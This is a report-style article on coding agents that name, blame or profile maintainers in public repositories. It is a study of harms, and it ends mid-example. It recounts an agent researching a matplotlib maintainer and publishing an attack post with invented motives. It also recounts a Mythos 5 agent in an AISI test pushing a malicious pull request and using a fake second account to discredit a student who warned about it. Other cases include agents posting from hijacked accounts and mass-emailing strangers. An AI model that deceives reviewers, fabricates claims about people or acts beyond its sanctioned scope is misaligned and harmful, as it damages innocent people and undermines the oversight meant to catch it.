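# Coding agents that name or characterize maintainers and contributors in public threads

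## Coding agents in public repositories, and where people appear in the record

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read code, change it and post to a repository without a person typing each step. A repository stores a software project's files and their history, which records people's names or usernames next to what they did. On hosting platforms such as GitHub, anyone can read the public ones. Agents that work in public repositories read the same history and post in the same discussions as everyone else. Sometimes they write about the people rather than the code, naming who last changed a faulty line or who rejected a change and, in a few disclosed cases, judging the character of the person who rejected it. In the best documented case, from February 2026, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the Python plotting library matplotlib,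 after he rejected its change.

### One change, from report to merge

Most of these projects keep their history in Git, a version-control system that records changes as commits. WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026) defines a commit as a saved version of changes to a project. Git stores commit metadata with each one, including the names and email addresses of the author and whoever applied the change, and the times. Git takes the name and address from settings on the person's machine, so a contributor may appear under a legal name, a nickname or an address that reveals their employer.

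In an invented example, Priya uses a small library that extracts dates from text. She finds that it crashes on 29 February and opens an issue, which is a public report with a discussion underneath. Her username appears at the top, and anyone who replies adds their own.

Tom writes a fix. He doesn't have permission to change the project's code, so he copies the repository, commits the fix to his copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with its own public discussion. In this report, "issue thread" covers discussions of both issues and pull requests. The pull request shows Tom's username as the proposer, and his commit carries his name and email address. He is now a contributor, meaning someone who has proposed or made a change to a project.

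Dana is a maintainer, with authority to accept or reject changes. Tom asks her by username for a review. She comments on particular lines, then either approves the change or asks for more work. She may also merge the change into the project or close it unmerged. The platform displays each of these actions under her name.

The record does not always show why a pull request was rejected. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read 654 rejected pull requests, 545 from five coding agents and 109 from human developers, and found no clear reviewer feedback in 67.9% of them. Some of these were not refused by a maintainer, since authors also close their own pull requests without comment. But a maintainer's name often appears next to an unexplained refusal.

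Names in the record stay useful long after a change is merged. The command `git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line of a file and that commit's author, so a developer puzzled by a line can ask the person who last changed it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists accountability among five roles of the pull request, which records who proposed a change and who approved it. Names also help newcomers earn trust. The paper cites older research in which the people who merge changes relied on a contributor's reputation, and project owners judged newcomers by their visible activity before giving them the right to commit.

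### What an agent can do there

Early coding assistants suggested lines and completed functions. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes the newer agents as taking instructions, working across several files, running tests and submitting code for review. In Dana's project, an agent could do everything Tom did.

An agent with a command line can list every commit and its author, or run git blame on any file. It can also search GitHub for the public pull requests that Dana has reviewed. It needs no permission from the project to read any of this. To post, it needs an access token, which works like a password for an account. With the token, it can open issues and pull requests and comment in any thread that accepts comments. If it can also write to a repository of its own, it can publish a web page using GitHub's free service for turning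 repositories into public websites.

A maintainer can keep all of an agent's code out of a project but may have no say over what the agent publishes about her. A maintainer must accept a code change before it becomes part of the project. A comment, by default, appears at once, and the platform notifies the people who follow the thread. The agent can also publish a page on its own site without going through the project.

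Readers can't always tell when an agent is posting. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), GitHub Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, but a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the username of the developer who started the agent. Kraishan's statement in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) that agents open pull requests "under their own name" is therefore only partly right. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) identified Codex, Copilot and Cursor by the prefix of the branch name, Devin by its bot account, and Claude Code by a co-author line in the pull request's text. A comment has no branch and often no co-author line, so if a sharp remark about Dana appears under Tom's username, she may have no way to tell whether Tom wrote it.

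### Agents with and without someone watching

A developer using an interactive assistant makes a request, reads the result and decides what to do with it. If the assistant drafts a comment that accuses Dana of breaking the date code, the developer can see it before Dana does, as long as he has kept the setting that requires his approval for such actions.

An unattended agent starts on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new issue or a failed test. It uses credentials supplied beforehand by its operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. Nobody reads its drafts unless the operator has built in a pause for review. GitHub supports such agents through Agentic Workflows, which run them inside its automation service. GitHub describes these workflows as having constrained outputs and comprehensive logging. An operator who runs an agent on a private server chooses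 whether to constrain its outputs or log its activity.

Plenty of real use falls between these two. A developer assigns a task, does something else and returns to a finished pull request. Nadi (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 Copilot pull requests with public session data. In 58% of them no human intervened, and where developers did step in, the median was two rounds of exchange. Somebody may still have chosen the task and somebody may have read the result, but the figure suggests that agents often work through to a public pull request with nobody steering. Delegation is also growing faster than conversation. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of GitHub's annual Octoverse report, reports that use of Copilot's delegated cloud agent grew 230% in the year, compared with 85% for its chat-style agent.

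Most pull requests by coding agents seem to involve few people. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) covers research by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou, who sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer did the reviewing and the fixing. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports a similar pattern in 33,596 agent pull requests from late December 2024 to the end of July 2025, of which only 39.7% drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Agents therefore probably rarely argue with strangers about rejected changes, though that is when a maintainer has most to worry about.

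OpenClaw, an open-source program for running autonomous agents, has made that situation easier to produce. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reported that OpenClaw lets almost anyone set up an agent that searches open-source projects for bugs and submits reports to maintainers on its own. The operator can describe the agent's character in a text file and needs no standing in the projects the agent contacts.

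### How much agents contribute

The largest count is GitHub's own, from its Octoverse report for 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the main figures. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The September share amounted to 110 million pull requests, roughly six times the March number. The report's activity totals generally include private repositories as well as public ones, so the 110 million may include pull requests that the public can't see.

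Sources give two different dates for an older figure of 17 million agent pull requests a month. Treude and Baltes date it to June 2026. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu*, a Turkish article relaying reporting by The Information, gives about 4 million for September 2025 and more than 17 million for March 2026. March looks right, since a sixth of 110 million is a little over 18 million.

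Datasets drawn from public repositories are smaller and mostly older. Nakashima and colleagues report that AIDev, the dataset used in much of the research on agent pull requests, holds 932,791 of them from 1 January to 1 August 2025. That is less than one per cent of the number GitHub counted for September 2026 alone. Findings based on AIDev therefore describe agents from before the surge. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked at projects instead of pull requests and found traces of coding agents in 22.20% to 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects as of 21 February 2026.

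*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) followed 391 Java repositories from 1 January 2025 to 30 April 2026. Agents had supported 18,375 of the 114,134 merged pull requests, about 16%, and 40% of the agent-supported ones came in the last two months. The study chose repositories that contained agent work, so the 16% is weak evidence about Java projects in general, but the concentration in the last two months is consistent with GitHub's curve.

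Pull requests also show only part of the activity. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories with snapshots from December 2024 to April 2026, found that the agents appearing in commits barely overlapped with those appearing in pull requests. The volume also varies widely between projects. In Raida and Hou's data from mid-2025, the median repository had one or two agent pull requests in three months, but Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that some projects now receive hundreds of bug reports at one time, where a popular project used to get two or three a week.

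All of these datasets count code or reports rather than remarks about people, so even the 110 million gives only a rough idea of how many occasions there are for an agent to make such a remark. It can't be used to work out how often agents do so.

### Five kinds of statement about a person

Statements about people in these threads run from the harmless to the seriously damaging. The examples below are invented, and all concern Dana.

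| Statement | Example | What a reader could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "@dana, could you review this? You know the date code." | Nothing to check: it is a request |
| Attribution | "Dana last changed this line, in March." | The commit |
| Blame | "Dana caused the crash." | The commit, plus a test that shows the crash began with it |
| Characterization | "Dana is protecting her turf." | Nothing in the repository can settle it |
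| Published profile | A web page that lists the changes Dana has rejected, names her employer and explains her motives | The list, but not the explanation |

Software projects rely on mentions and attributions to get work done. In a project with forty contributors, a request for review can put a question about the date code in front of the person who understands it. Attribution, a statement that a named person made a particular change or decision, serves the same purpose. It is also easy to correct, because anyone can run the same command, such as git blame, and check. That command has an unfortunate name, since it only attributes a line to the last person who changed it and doesn't show whether the change was a mistake.

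Developers often write "this commit introduced the crash," and they should, because it helps everyone know where to look. But an agent that writes "Dana introduced the crash" blames Dana, who may have been applying someone else's fix or whose change may have exposed an existing fault. An agent that has only run git blame has no grounds for holding her responsible.

Characterization, a statement about a named person's motives, competence or character, goes beyond the evidence in the repository. The record can show that Dana closed a pull request, but not that she did so to keep control of the project. If she gave no reason, anyone who states a motive is making it up. In the matplotlib case, according to Axios, the agent wrote of Shambaugh's refusal, "This is ego and insecurity, not project protection."

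Public shaming was part of open source before coding agents arrived. Nakashima and colleagues found a project owner who closed a pull request written by Claude Code and promised to "name and shame such contributions" with a "SLOP" label. The owner was criticizing the contribution, but Claude Code posts from its user's account, so a person's username may well have appeared beside the label.

A published profile does harm by gathering separate events and suggesting a motive that connects them. It might list a change Dana rejected next to a similar change of her own that she merged. Each entry may be true and bother nobody in its own thread, but readers who check the entries and find them accurate may also believe the motive. Dana can hide an abusive comment in her project or lock its thread, but she cannot edit a profile on someone else's site, and people who have never heard of her library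 can find the page by searching for her name.

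## The matplotlib case of February 2026: what the agent did

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh called itself MJ Rathbun, posted on GitHub as crabby-rathbun, and ran on OpenClaw. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, a timeline that draws on the pull request thread and press coverage, says the account opened on 31 January 2026, ten days before the agent submitted its change to matplotlib. By 12 February the agent had published 26 posts on its own website. It routinely blogged about its work, and its post from the day before the attack describes a failed build.

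### The change and the issue behind it

Matplotlib's code used `np.column_stack`, from the numerical library NumPy, in 52 places to join arrays of numbers side by side. Shambaugh had noticed that it could be faster to stack the arrays as rows with `np.vstack` and then flip the rows into columns with `.T`. `np.column_stack` interleaves the numbers in memory as it copies them, which is slow, while `np.vstack` copies each array in one block and `.T` moves no data.

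In the second part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he found this improvement, described the solution and ran the benchmarks himself, which took longer than making the change would have. He wrote it up as issue 31130 so that a beginner could do it. The issue carried the label "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which projects use for small jobs that let a newcomer make a real change with a maintainer's help.

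The agent took the job on 10 February, opened pull request 31132, and described the work the same day in *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026). It had written a script that replaced all 52 uses across 20 files with the faster method, and the project's automatic build failed almost immediately. The faster method works only when the arrays have compatible shapes, but the script had also applied it where a three-column table was paired with a single list. The agent cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the build passed. A day later it described three places in three files, so it had either trimmed the change again or miscounted.

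The agent advertised a 36% speed-up, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. A commenter on the forum Lemmy, nimble@programming.dev, pointed out that both figures came from Shambaugh's issue. They match to the hundredth of a microsecond, which two separate benchmark runs would be unlikely to do. The commenter also noted that 36% is the reduction in running time. The gain in speed is about 57%, so the agent understated the improvement. The issue also included a case in which the time fell by only 24%.

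### The closure and the half hour after it

Shambaugh closed the request with a two-sentence comment saying that the agent's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was "intended for human contributors". He did not comment on the code. He later described the closure as routine, since matplotlib already required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change.

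Accounts of how long the request stayed open are hard to reconcile. In its second post about the affair, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent wrote that it went from submitting the change to being in a public battle over it in two hours. But its 10 February post already described the failed build, the repair and the wait for a review, which is a lot to fit into the first part of those two hours. Longterm Wiki dates the request to 10 February and the closure to 10 or 11 February, so the request could have been open for two hours or for most of a day. The agent's posts are all timestamped 12:00 am, probably by default, so they don't show how long it was open, and Shambaugh's posts give no figure.

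The sources agree more closely on when the agent replied. DeepakNess, in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, puts the reply about 30 minutes after the closure, and Longterm Wiki gives 30 to 40 minutes.

*Two Hours of War* includes the commands the agent ran in that time. It used GitHub's command-line tool to fetch Shambaugh's profile, search for the issues and pull requests he had opened in matplotlib, and look up its own closed request. A note above the first two commands reads "Research the target". The agent then wrote a post about him, published it on its website and commented on the closed pull request with a link. The link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. DeepakNess and Willison each copied the comment with a different address, which fits that account.

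The comment addressed Shambaugh by username and announced "a detailed response about your gatekeeping behavior". It also accused him of prejudice that was hurting matplotlib. Longterm Wiki lists 7 thumbs up, 245 thumbs down and 59 laughing reactions.

The post was titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. In the third part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the post was 1,100 words long. He also charted the account's activity and found that it continued for 59 hours without a real break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The post appeared eight hours in, which places it in the early hours of Wednesday 11 February or not long after. Shambaugh considers the unbroken activity good evidence that the agent was acting by itself, which others dispute.

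### The post, claim by claim

The post mixed publicly verifiable facts with claims that nobody could check. The table sorts the main claims in the post and in the comment linking to it by the agent's source and by type of statement.

| Claim about Shambaugh | Where it came from | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| He closed the pull request | The thread | Attribution |
| He decided that AI agents aren't welcome | His closing comment, stretched | Attribution, and wrong |
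| He hid comments from other bots | Apparently the issue thread | Attribution |
| He had at least seven performance changes merged, including one with a 25% speed-up | His contribution record | Attribution |
| He is a hypocrite | An inference from that record | Characterization |
| His prejudice is hurting matplotlib | Nothing in the record | Blame and characterization |
| He has a personal blog and outside projects, and is "better than this" | The wider web, plus a judgment | Characterization |
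| He asked himself what his value was if an AI could do this | Invention | Characterization |
| He felt threatened, was insecure and was guarding a "little fiefdom" | Speculation | Characterization |

The whole post is a published profile of the maintainer. The agent mentions the maintainer without characterizing them only once, by username in the comment that links to the post, and an accusation immediately follows.

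The agent opened by saying that Shambaugh had closed the request for reasons other than the code being wrong or breaking anything. That was accurate about his reason, but readers would naturally also take it to mean that the work had gone smoothly. The agent's first attempt had failed the build, as the agent had reported on its own blog one day earlier.

The agent then presented the closure as one man's decision about AI agents in general. Shambaugh closed the request under a project policy that asks for a person who understands the code and can answer for it, and the issue was one the project had set aside for beginners. Neither rule keeps out all code written with AI. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent quoted what Shambaugh had said about human contributors when he explained the closure, but treated it as an admission of prejudice.

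The claim about hidden comments is harder to judge because Shambaugh, in his first account, reproduces the accusation without confirming or denying it. Maintainers routinely hide comments, often because they are spam or off topic. If Shambaugh did hide the comments, that shows he moderated the thread, and the agent added the motive.

The charge of hypocrisy took the most research. Rathbun found that Shambaugh had a record of merged performance work and compared his 25% improvement with the agent's 36%. But Shambaugh had found and measured the 36% improvement himself, then left it for a beginner to implement. The agent had searched for issues he wrote as well as his pull requests, so it could have seen that he wrote issue 31130. The comparison also looks odd because the percentages are for different operations, and ranking them requires knowing how much time a program spends on each.

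Shambaugh's merged changes don't conflict with closing this one either. A maintainer can write performance code and still save a particular piece of it for someone who is learning. The charge would be fair only if he had let other people's agents take beginner issues or had taken them himself, and the parts of the post he excerpted show neither.

The agent also drew on material about the maintainer that had nothing to do with matplotlib. Longterm Wiki lists his personal blog, his topographic mapping and his computer models of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device. None of it is damaging, but the agent used it to argue that he was "better than this", which helped turn a complaint about one pull request into a description of him as a person.

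Shambaugh says that the post also presented "hallucinated details as truth", but his first account doesn't list them. One clear invention in the text he reproduced is the question "If an AI can do this, what's my value?", which the agent put in quotation marks as though it were Shambaugh's private thought. He had not said this. The agent began the passage by saying that this was what it thought had happened, so a careful reader could see that it was guessing. But it then stated its guess as fact, calling the closure "insecurity, plain and simple", and went on to ask whether gatekeepers like Shambaugh should decide who contributes "based on prejudice".

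The agent described all this approvingly in *Two Hours of War*. Under the heading "Counterattack", it wrote that it had made the post a permanent public record. One lesson it drew was "Research is weaponizable", explaining that a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents in support of rights for AI contributors.

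### The replies, the apology and the end of the activity

The maintainers' replies were calmer than the post. Longterm Wiki quotes Jess Klymak, a core maintainer: "AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." Tim Hoffmann explained that reviewers' time is scarce in open source, so matplotlib's policy is that the person who runs an agent should review its code.

Shambaugh replied to the agent at length and politely. He called the post "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed" and said its personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban. He held off because nobody had dealt with such a situation before. He held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. He also told the agent it could have left a comment asking for an explanation instead. It could have avoided the dispute by reading the discussion under the issue before starting work. Shambaugh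 later said he wrote the reply mostly for future agents that might read the page.

Longterm Wiki dates the agent's apology to later on 11 February. In the thread, the agent told Shambaugh that its earlier response had been "inappropriate and personal". It also published a third post, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, in which it acknowledged breaking the project's code of conduct. The apology in the thread didn't retract any particular claim, so a reader would not learn from it that the 36% was Shambaugh's own figure or that the agent had made up his thoughts.

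It is unclear what became of the original post. Longterm Wiki says that the agent removed or renamed it. But the fourth part of Shambaugh's account, which survives as a copy on Longterm Wiki titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, still linked to the address that the agent had given in *Two Hours of War*. That suggests the post stayed up, or at least came back.

On 12 February the story reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News, and Shambaugh published his first account. The maintainers locked the thread that day, after more than 180 comments, but the agent still had its site and its account.

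The 59-hour run ended on Friday morning, 13 February, but Shambaugh reported the following week that the agent was still submitting changes to other projects and blogging. In one comment, the agent said it had since received guidance not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, though Shambaugh found the comment too confused to rely on. The activity appears to have ended around 17 February, since Shambaugh wrote in his fourth post that the operator had kept the agent running for six days after the attack post appeared. He wrote this after the operator had come forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack.

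### Whether the code should have been judged on its own

Apart from its accusations, the post argues that a project should judge code by what it does, whoever wrote it, and many people accept this. People who use matplotlib gain from a faster function whether a person or a program sped it up. Shambaugh's closing comment also gave no technical reason that the agent could have addressed by fixing the code, and the agent could not change the fact that it was an agent.

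Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. This was his impression, and he doesn't describe counting them. In the pull request thread, where readers could see the closing comment, fewer than 3% of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to the agent's comment were thumbs-up. Shambaugh's explanation is that people were persuaded when they had read only the agent's version. The gap fits this, though the two audiences surely differed in other ways.

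Shambaugh could have written the faster code himself in less time than he spent describing the change. The project's case rests partly on the issue's purpose, which was to bring in a new contributor who would learn how to make a change and might come back to make another. The agent could not be that contributor, however good its code was, so "Judge the code" is not a reply to this part of the case.

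It is a stronger objection to the general rule that a human must stand behind new code. The maintainers defend that rule on the grounds that they are volunteers, poor contributions have surged, and someone has to read each one to know whether it is any good. In his reply to the agent, Shambaugh listed speed as one goal among several, alongside the burden of review, trust and the health of the community. He added that matplotlib makes pictures for human eyes, so much of its upkeep needs a person to look at the result. That last point is weak for this change, which wasn't meant to alter any picture. The point about reviewing is stronger, because it took a failed build to expose a basic mistake in the agent's first version, and no person had offered to check the second.

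Longterm Wiki says that nobody independently verified the 36% improvement before the closure, but Shambaugh had measured it on his machine when he wrote the issue. In later discussion, the maintainers decided that the gain was too fragile and too machine-dependent, and that they would not have merged the change anyway. So the closure did not harm matplotlib, and the charge that Shambaugh was hurting the project fails even by the agent's own standard of performance.

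That later decision creates an awkward problem for the project. John, a reader commenting on the second part of Shambaugh's account, pointed out that a human beginner who took on the issue would have wasted the same effort. He thought the maintainers could have avoided the drama by rejecting the request on technical grounds. Another reader replied that a human would at least have learned something from the feedback. Both have a point, but Shambaugh says the technical decision came out of further discussion, so he probably couldn't have given it as his reason when he closed the request.

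Hacker News commenter mike_hearn offered a different defence of the agent, arguing that it had only copied what people do. He wrote that when maintainers refused to add codes of conduct to their projects, the refusal very commonly led to public posts accusing them of prejudice. He offered no count, but many maintainers would recognise the behaviour he describes. It may help explain where an agent would pick up the form of such a post, but it does not support what this one said about Shambaugh.

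## Other reported cases and how common the behaviour is

Nobody seems to have documented a second case like matplotlib's, in which an agent published an attack on the maintainer who had rejected its pull request. The other episodes disclosed in 2025 and 2026 resemble it only in part. The closest in a code repository took place during a British government test, when an agent used two false identities to contradict a student who had correctly warned a maintainer about the agent's code.

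### The search for a second attack

Some coverage makes agents' attacks after a rejection sound more established than they are. Axios wrote in March 2026 that "not all AI agents take rejection well", but its only example was the attack on Shambaugh. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, called the attack a "new type of harassment" the week it happened, and was also writing about one case.

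Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, would probably have seen personal attacks by coding agents if they were routine. He closed curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws, after a flood of poor AI-written reports. Axios says he estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, and he complained about the wasted time and the mental toll. Open Source For You's *GitHub Machine Accounts In Spotlight After AI Agent Shames Project Maintainer* quotes him on the matplotlib case as saying that AI-assisted reports are common and that curl has "zero tolerance" for personal attacks. His experience is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because people probably sent many of those reports themselves with an AI's help, and such reports don't show how an unattended agent responds to a refusal.

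On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson of the quality-assurance team for Fedora, a Linux distribution, wrote to a contributor named Nathan Giovannini and copied in two public mailing lists. He said that Giovannini appeared to be using "some kind of agentic AI system" to resolve bugs. The apparent agent kept assigning bugs to Giovannini's account, though he didn't maintain the affected software. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an article from the Linux news site LWN, reports that the agent also made up unhelpful replies to bug reports and persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Fedora's installer.

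Giovannini replied that someone had compromised his credentials and that he wasn't behind the agent. Williamson passed this on to Fedora's mailing lists (2026) less than ninety minutes after his first message. It's FOSS reports the hijacking as fact, but Williamson was relaying what Giovannini had told him. That leaves open who ran the agent and how closely they directed it.

LWN lists complaining about rejection among the things agents apparently do, but complaining about a decision is milder than attacking the person who made it. Giovannini probably suffered most in public. The agent posted from his account, so Williamson reasonably took its behaviour for Giovannini's and said so in front of the whole project. Williamson was polite and corrected himself quickly, but his first message is still in the archive.

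The nearest parallel to the matplotlib post comes from Wikipedia. An agent called Tom edited there as TomWikiAssist until early March 2026, when editors identified it and blocked it for running bot scripts without approval. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote on its blog on 12 March that the block was fair, but complained that there had been "no triggering event". 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes another post objecting that editors had interrogated the agent about "whether I was real enough" to have chosen its own topics. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent had also filed a conduct complaint against human editors.

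Like Rathbun, this agent lost access and took the dispute to a site that the people who had refused it didn't control. The passages that Gizmodo and 404 Media quote are about how the editors treated the agent and don't profile any one editor. It's hard to say how far the agent acted on its own. It wrote of its articles, "I chose them", but a language model could produce that sentence whether or not its operator had picked the topics.

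### Two false accounts and a student's warning

The clearest evidence of an agent pressing people in a public thread comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what advanced models can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

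In the most serious run, between 25 and 28 July, an agent running Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a small network-scanning program called myNetwork was connected to its task. It opened a malicious pull request there, presented as a fix for a crash. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the pull request and warned on the project's message board that it contained hidden malware. He had no role in the project and was looking for ways to build his coding portfolio after more than 20 internship rejections. Reuters (2026) was the first to identify him and checked his account against archived GitHub messages and emails.

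The agent replied from miraholt31, the account that had opened the request. It denied that anything in the request downloaded or ran other code, and it kept urging the maintainer to merge. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent also claimed at one point that it had left the suspicious code in by accident after private testing, which is hard to reconcile with its denial.

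Then a second account appeared under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. The same agent controlled it. "Brandt" claimed to be a user who ran into the crash every day, and said she had reviewed the code herself and found no malware. The first account thanked her for the "independent verification".

Willison (2026) reproduces these comments from AISI's technical paper, but they aren't the agent's exact words. WorkOS explains that AISI staff rewrote Brandt's comment for publication, keeping its subject, length and tone. They seem to have done the same with Demir's warning, which reads differently in the archived copy that Reuters quotes.

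The quoted comments dispute what Demir said about the code, which is normal in a review, and none of them calls him incompetent or speculates about his motives. But he was right, and the independent reviewer who disagreed with him didn't exist. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it before deciding to stand by his warning. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons".

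Experts who spoke to Reuters saw this as an attempt to publicly discredit Demir. That seems fair, even though the agent didn't insult Demir. If the maintainer had believed Brandt, the thread would have shown two developers agreeing that a student had falsely accused one of them. Outside the thread, the agent also researched the project's maintainers and emailed developers under invented names. AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

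The evidence that the agent acted without direction is much stronger here than in the matplotlib case. AISI set the task and reviewed the transcripts, and it says that nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone. It describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agent knew it was dealing with the real world. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

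The Mythos agent also applied pressure for a different purpose than Rathbun did. Its request was still open, and it was trying to win over the person who could accept it, whereas Rathbun's post came after the request was closed and was unlikely to get the code merged.

### The email to Rob Pike

In the earliest of these episodes, on 25 December 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received an email signed "Claude Opus 4.5 Model". Gizmodo reports that the email praised his achievements and expressed "deep gratitude" for his contributions to computing. Pike posted a furious reply on Bluesky. He swore at the people responsible, condemned the waste and social damage he saw in the technology, and objected to having their machines thank him for "striving for simpler software".

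The sender was an agent in AI Village, a project that gives agents open-ended goals and lets the public watch their screens. The goal that week was to perform random acts of kindness. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's _F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious_, the agents interpreted this as "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". JavaScript developer Dan Abramov and Python creator Guido van Rossum also complained. AI Village says the agents then began designing ways to ask for consent first.

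The agent appears to have found Pike's address in commit metadata. Willison (2025) examined the agent's log and noted that the agent could retrieve a commit author's full email address from GitHub. The log also shows that it typed the subject line in one session and planned to finish the message in another. Its Sent folder already held 58 emails. The agents chose to email strangers as an act of kindness, in pursuit of a goal that people had set.

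The AI Village agent's thank-you message to Pike was unsolicited and private, so it isn't a case of an agent attacking or describing someone in a public thread. But both agents started by using a person's records. Rathbun searched Shambaugh's record for material for an attack, and the AI Village agent got Pike's address from a commit.

### What studies of tone can measure

No published study appears to have measured how often agents write rude comments, or how often they mention or judge named people. Research on agent pull requests mostly deals with the code and whether projects accept it.

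The nearest figure is for toxicity in GitHub conversations in general. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) analysed 124,757 conversations from 340 repositories and found toxicity in 0.76% of them, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.6%. Toxicity was more common in rejected pull requests and longer discussions, and substantially more common in projects with weaker governance, such as those with few administrators or little organisational backing.

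That makes hostility more likely in a rejected pull request, whoever is involved, but it doesn't show how agents behave there. Agents might be toxic less often than people, since developers generally train language models to be polite, or more often if operators give them combative personalities. The 0.76% is also a share of conversations, and one conversation can contain dozens of comments.

Toxicity doesn't measure this problem well. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an agent that would monitor review comments and respond to hostile ones. The paper defines a toxic review comment as aggressive, insulting or profoundly negative language that attacks the pull request's author. In the matplotlib case, the pull request's author was the attacker, and most of the attack appeared on another website. Brandt's comments were friendly throughout. A tool that looks for insults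 would probably not have flagged them, and it would probably also miss a made-up motive if it were worded politely.

A more useful study would sort agents' posted comments by how they refer to people, from plain mentions to characterizations, and do the same for human comments in similar threads. Researchers would first have to identify which comments came from agents.

They would also need a very large sample. If one agent pull request in a million led to an attack on a maintainer (an invented rate), the AIDev dataset, which has fewer than a million agent pull requests, could easily contain no example. At the same rate, GitHub's 110 million pull requests for September 2026 would have led to up to 110 attacks that month. The behaviour could therefore be too rare for researchers to find in their data and still affect many maintainers.

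### Why the disclosed cases do not give a rate

AISI's figures are the only ones here that include the total number of runs, so they are the only ones that give a rate. Agents took unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. This happened in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, which included two such actions, and none of the 44 runs with other models.

These percentages don't measure how often an agent will target a person, even in a test. The 19 actions included many that weren't aimed at anyone, such as appealing against an account suspension. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other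 settings. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour that it had missed. The scan could produce a better estimate for tests, but ordinary use has different tasks and safeguards.

Nobody knows how often agents in public repositories attack maintainers after a rejection. Finding out would require counting the rejections that unattended agents received and responded to. The number of agent pull requests is a poor substitute, because many agents stop after submitting the code and never read the reply.

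The count of attacks is just as unreliable, since it depends on who notices them and who chooses to speak. Shambaugh wrote at least four posts about his case, Pike is famous, and AISI was examining its own systems. A volunteer who hides a nasty comment on a small project and never mentions it is not counted. Demir thought his opponent was a human hacker until AISI contacted him. If the agent's operator had been less watchful or less open, its comments would have passed for a person's.

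Misattribution can also inflate the count. A person can write an attack and blame it on an agent, or give an agent instructions and deny it afterwards. News coverage doesn't help much with either problem. Editors have less reason to report the tenth attack than the first, so a few months without news stories would not show that agents had stopped.

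## What commit history shows about a person, and what it does not

An agent that writes about a contributor usually learns from Git what that person did. The quickest tool is `git blame`, but it shows only the last person to change each line, and that change often has little to do with why the line fails.

### The bug on Ana's line

In an invented example, a library plans parcel deliveries. In 2022 Ben wrote a function for it that calculates the average parcel weight in a shipment. Because the function divides by the number of parcels, a shipment with none would crash the program, but code in another file rejected empty shipments, so this couldn't happen. Chen reviewed and approved the change.

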